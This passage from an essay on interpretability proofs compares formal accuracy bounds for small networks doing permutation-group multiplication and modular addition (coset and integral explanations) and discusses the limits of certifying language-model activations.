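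Their own explanation fills in more of the calculation. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors, for example five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one unit for each pair of them. The score for a candidate answer z, given inputs x and y, is a sum of terms like this:

−Σ b·ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ × ReLU(a·(b − b′))

Here ρ turns a rearrangement into a matrix, b and b′ run over the set of vectors, and a is a fixed vector. The inputs appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the rearrangement that changes nothing exactly when z is the correct answer. Different inputs therefore only shuffle the same 120 scores among the candidates, and the correct answer wins by the same margin every time. The proof has three steps:

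1. Build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, and run it once to find the margin.
2. For each input pair, calculate an upper bound on how much of that margin the real network's deviations from the formula could remove.
3. Count the pair as correct if the margin is larger than this bound.

The idealised network is in effect an extracted law, with the margin as its tolerance. This tolerance is unusually well justified because an error smaller than the margin can't change the answer.

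The second step still goes through all 14,400 pairs, but it bounds the 120 scores together instead of calculating each one. The proof took 0.75 seconds, about a third of the time for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks, but for most of the others the guarantee was near zero. Inspection showed that 45 of the 100 networks didn't fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7 per cent.

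The 0.75 seconds don't include the time spent finding the explanation, so the full process almost certainly takes longer than brute force on a problem this small. Wu and colleagues also searched for the vectors several times per network and kept the version with the best guarantee. This selection is harmless because a wrong explanation can only lower the guarantee, although in a statistical test it would be data dredging.

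A vacuous guarantee is weaker evidence than a good one. Wu and colleagues concede that their coset proof may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The last two rows of the table above show how much that can matter.

Their other criticism of the coset evidence is stronger. Stander and colleagues had supported their explanation by altering parts of the network and measuring how its accuracy and loss changed. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to networks that add numbers modulo 53 (they return the remainder after dividing the sum by 53). Because 53 is prime, these networks have no useful cosets, yet every alteration had an effect in the same direction as before. For example, swapping the weights for the first and second inputs reduced accuracy to 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent on S5. In Mayo's terms, the original test wasn't severe, since the coset explanation would have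 passed even on networks where it is false.

The disagreement has since moved to modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the coset work as refuting the claim that the matrix method is universal. It proposes approximate cosets, which are sets of inputs to which a unit responds similarly but not identically. These exist even when the modulus is prime.

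### A formula for modular addition

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, prove a bound for something closer to an ordinary extracted law. Their network adds two numbers a and b modulo 59 and gives a score to each possible answer c. Its MLP has 512 ReLU units, which fall into groups by frequency k. The units in a group approximate this integral:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

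The integral runs from −π to π, and the right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve. The unit's weights determine the rectangle's position φ and width, and the curve at φ gives its height. The short formula on the right therefore approximates what the group computes, and its error comes from measuring the area with rectangles.

The same Lipschitz argument bounds this error. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2 and bound the second part, whose curve has a slope of at most 2. At a distance d from a rectangle's position, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these differences, plus a small correction for imperfect angles, gives a bound that doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass over the units covers all 59³ = 205,379 combinations. The table gives the errors as a fraction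 of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proved bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are between 11 and 16 times too high. The rectangles overestimate the area where they are crowded and underestimate it where they are sparse, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently, so the proof assumes there is none. The bounds are still somewhat informative, since the formula "0" would have a relative error of 1.

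A bound on one part of a network also doesn't establish a law about the whole. The integral implies that the final scores should contain the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. A formula with this factor fits the scores with an R² of 0.86, but the same formula without it reaches 0.98. The units also carry a weaker second frequency, which the bound leaves out. This frequency compensates for the factor where the factor is close to zero.

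### Beyond the certified inputs

A proof bounds the disagreement between a law and the network only for the inputs it covers, and the disagreement can be any size elsewhere. For a law about an internal part of the network, it makes sense to record how often real inputs produce activations outside the certified box. For example, the language-model boxes contain the activations from the paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff generated, but another paraphrase of the same sentence may produce activations outside them.

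Certifying a whole language model would require linking the layers, so that each layer's box contains everything the previous layer can produce. The boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Checking every possible prompt instead is also infeasible. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because they couldn't have checked every longer one, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens.

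Rounding can also make the program people run differ from the one described in the proof. Wu and colleagues don't mention rounding when they describe their proof, while Gross and colleagues deal with it separately. It rarely matters when a law passes by a wide margin, but a law that passes by 0.0001 could fail in 32-bit arithmetic.

If the law is meant to describe the world, the tester also needs a bound on the difference between the network's outputs and the true values over the same inputs. A proof can cover that error for group multiplication, where the true answers are known, but the missing true values for galaxies can't be calculated from the network's weights.
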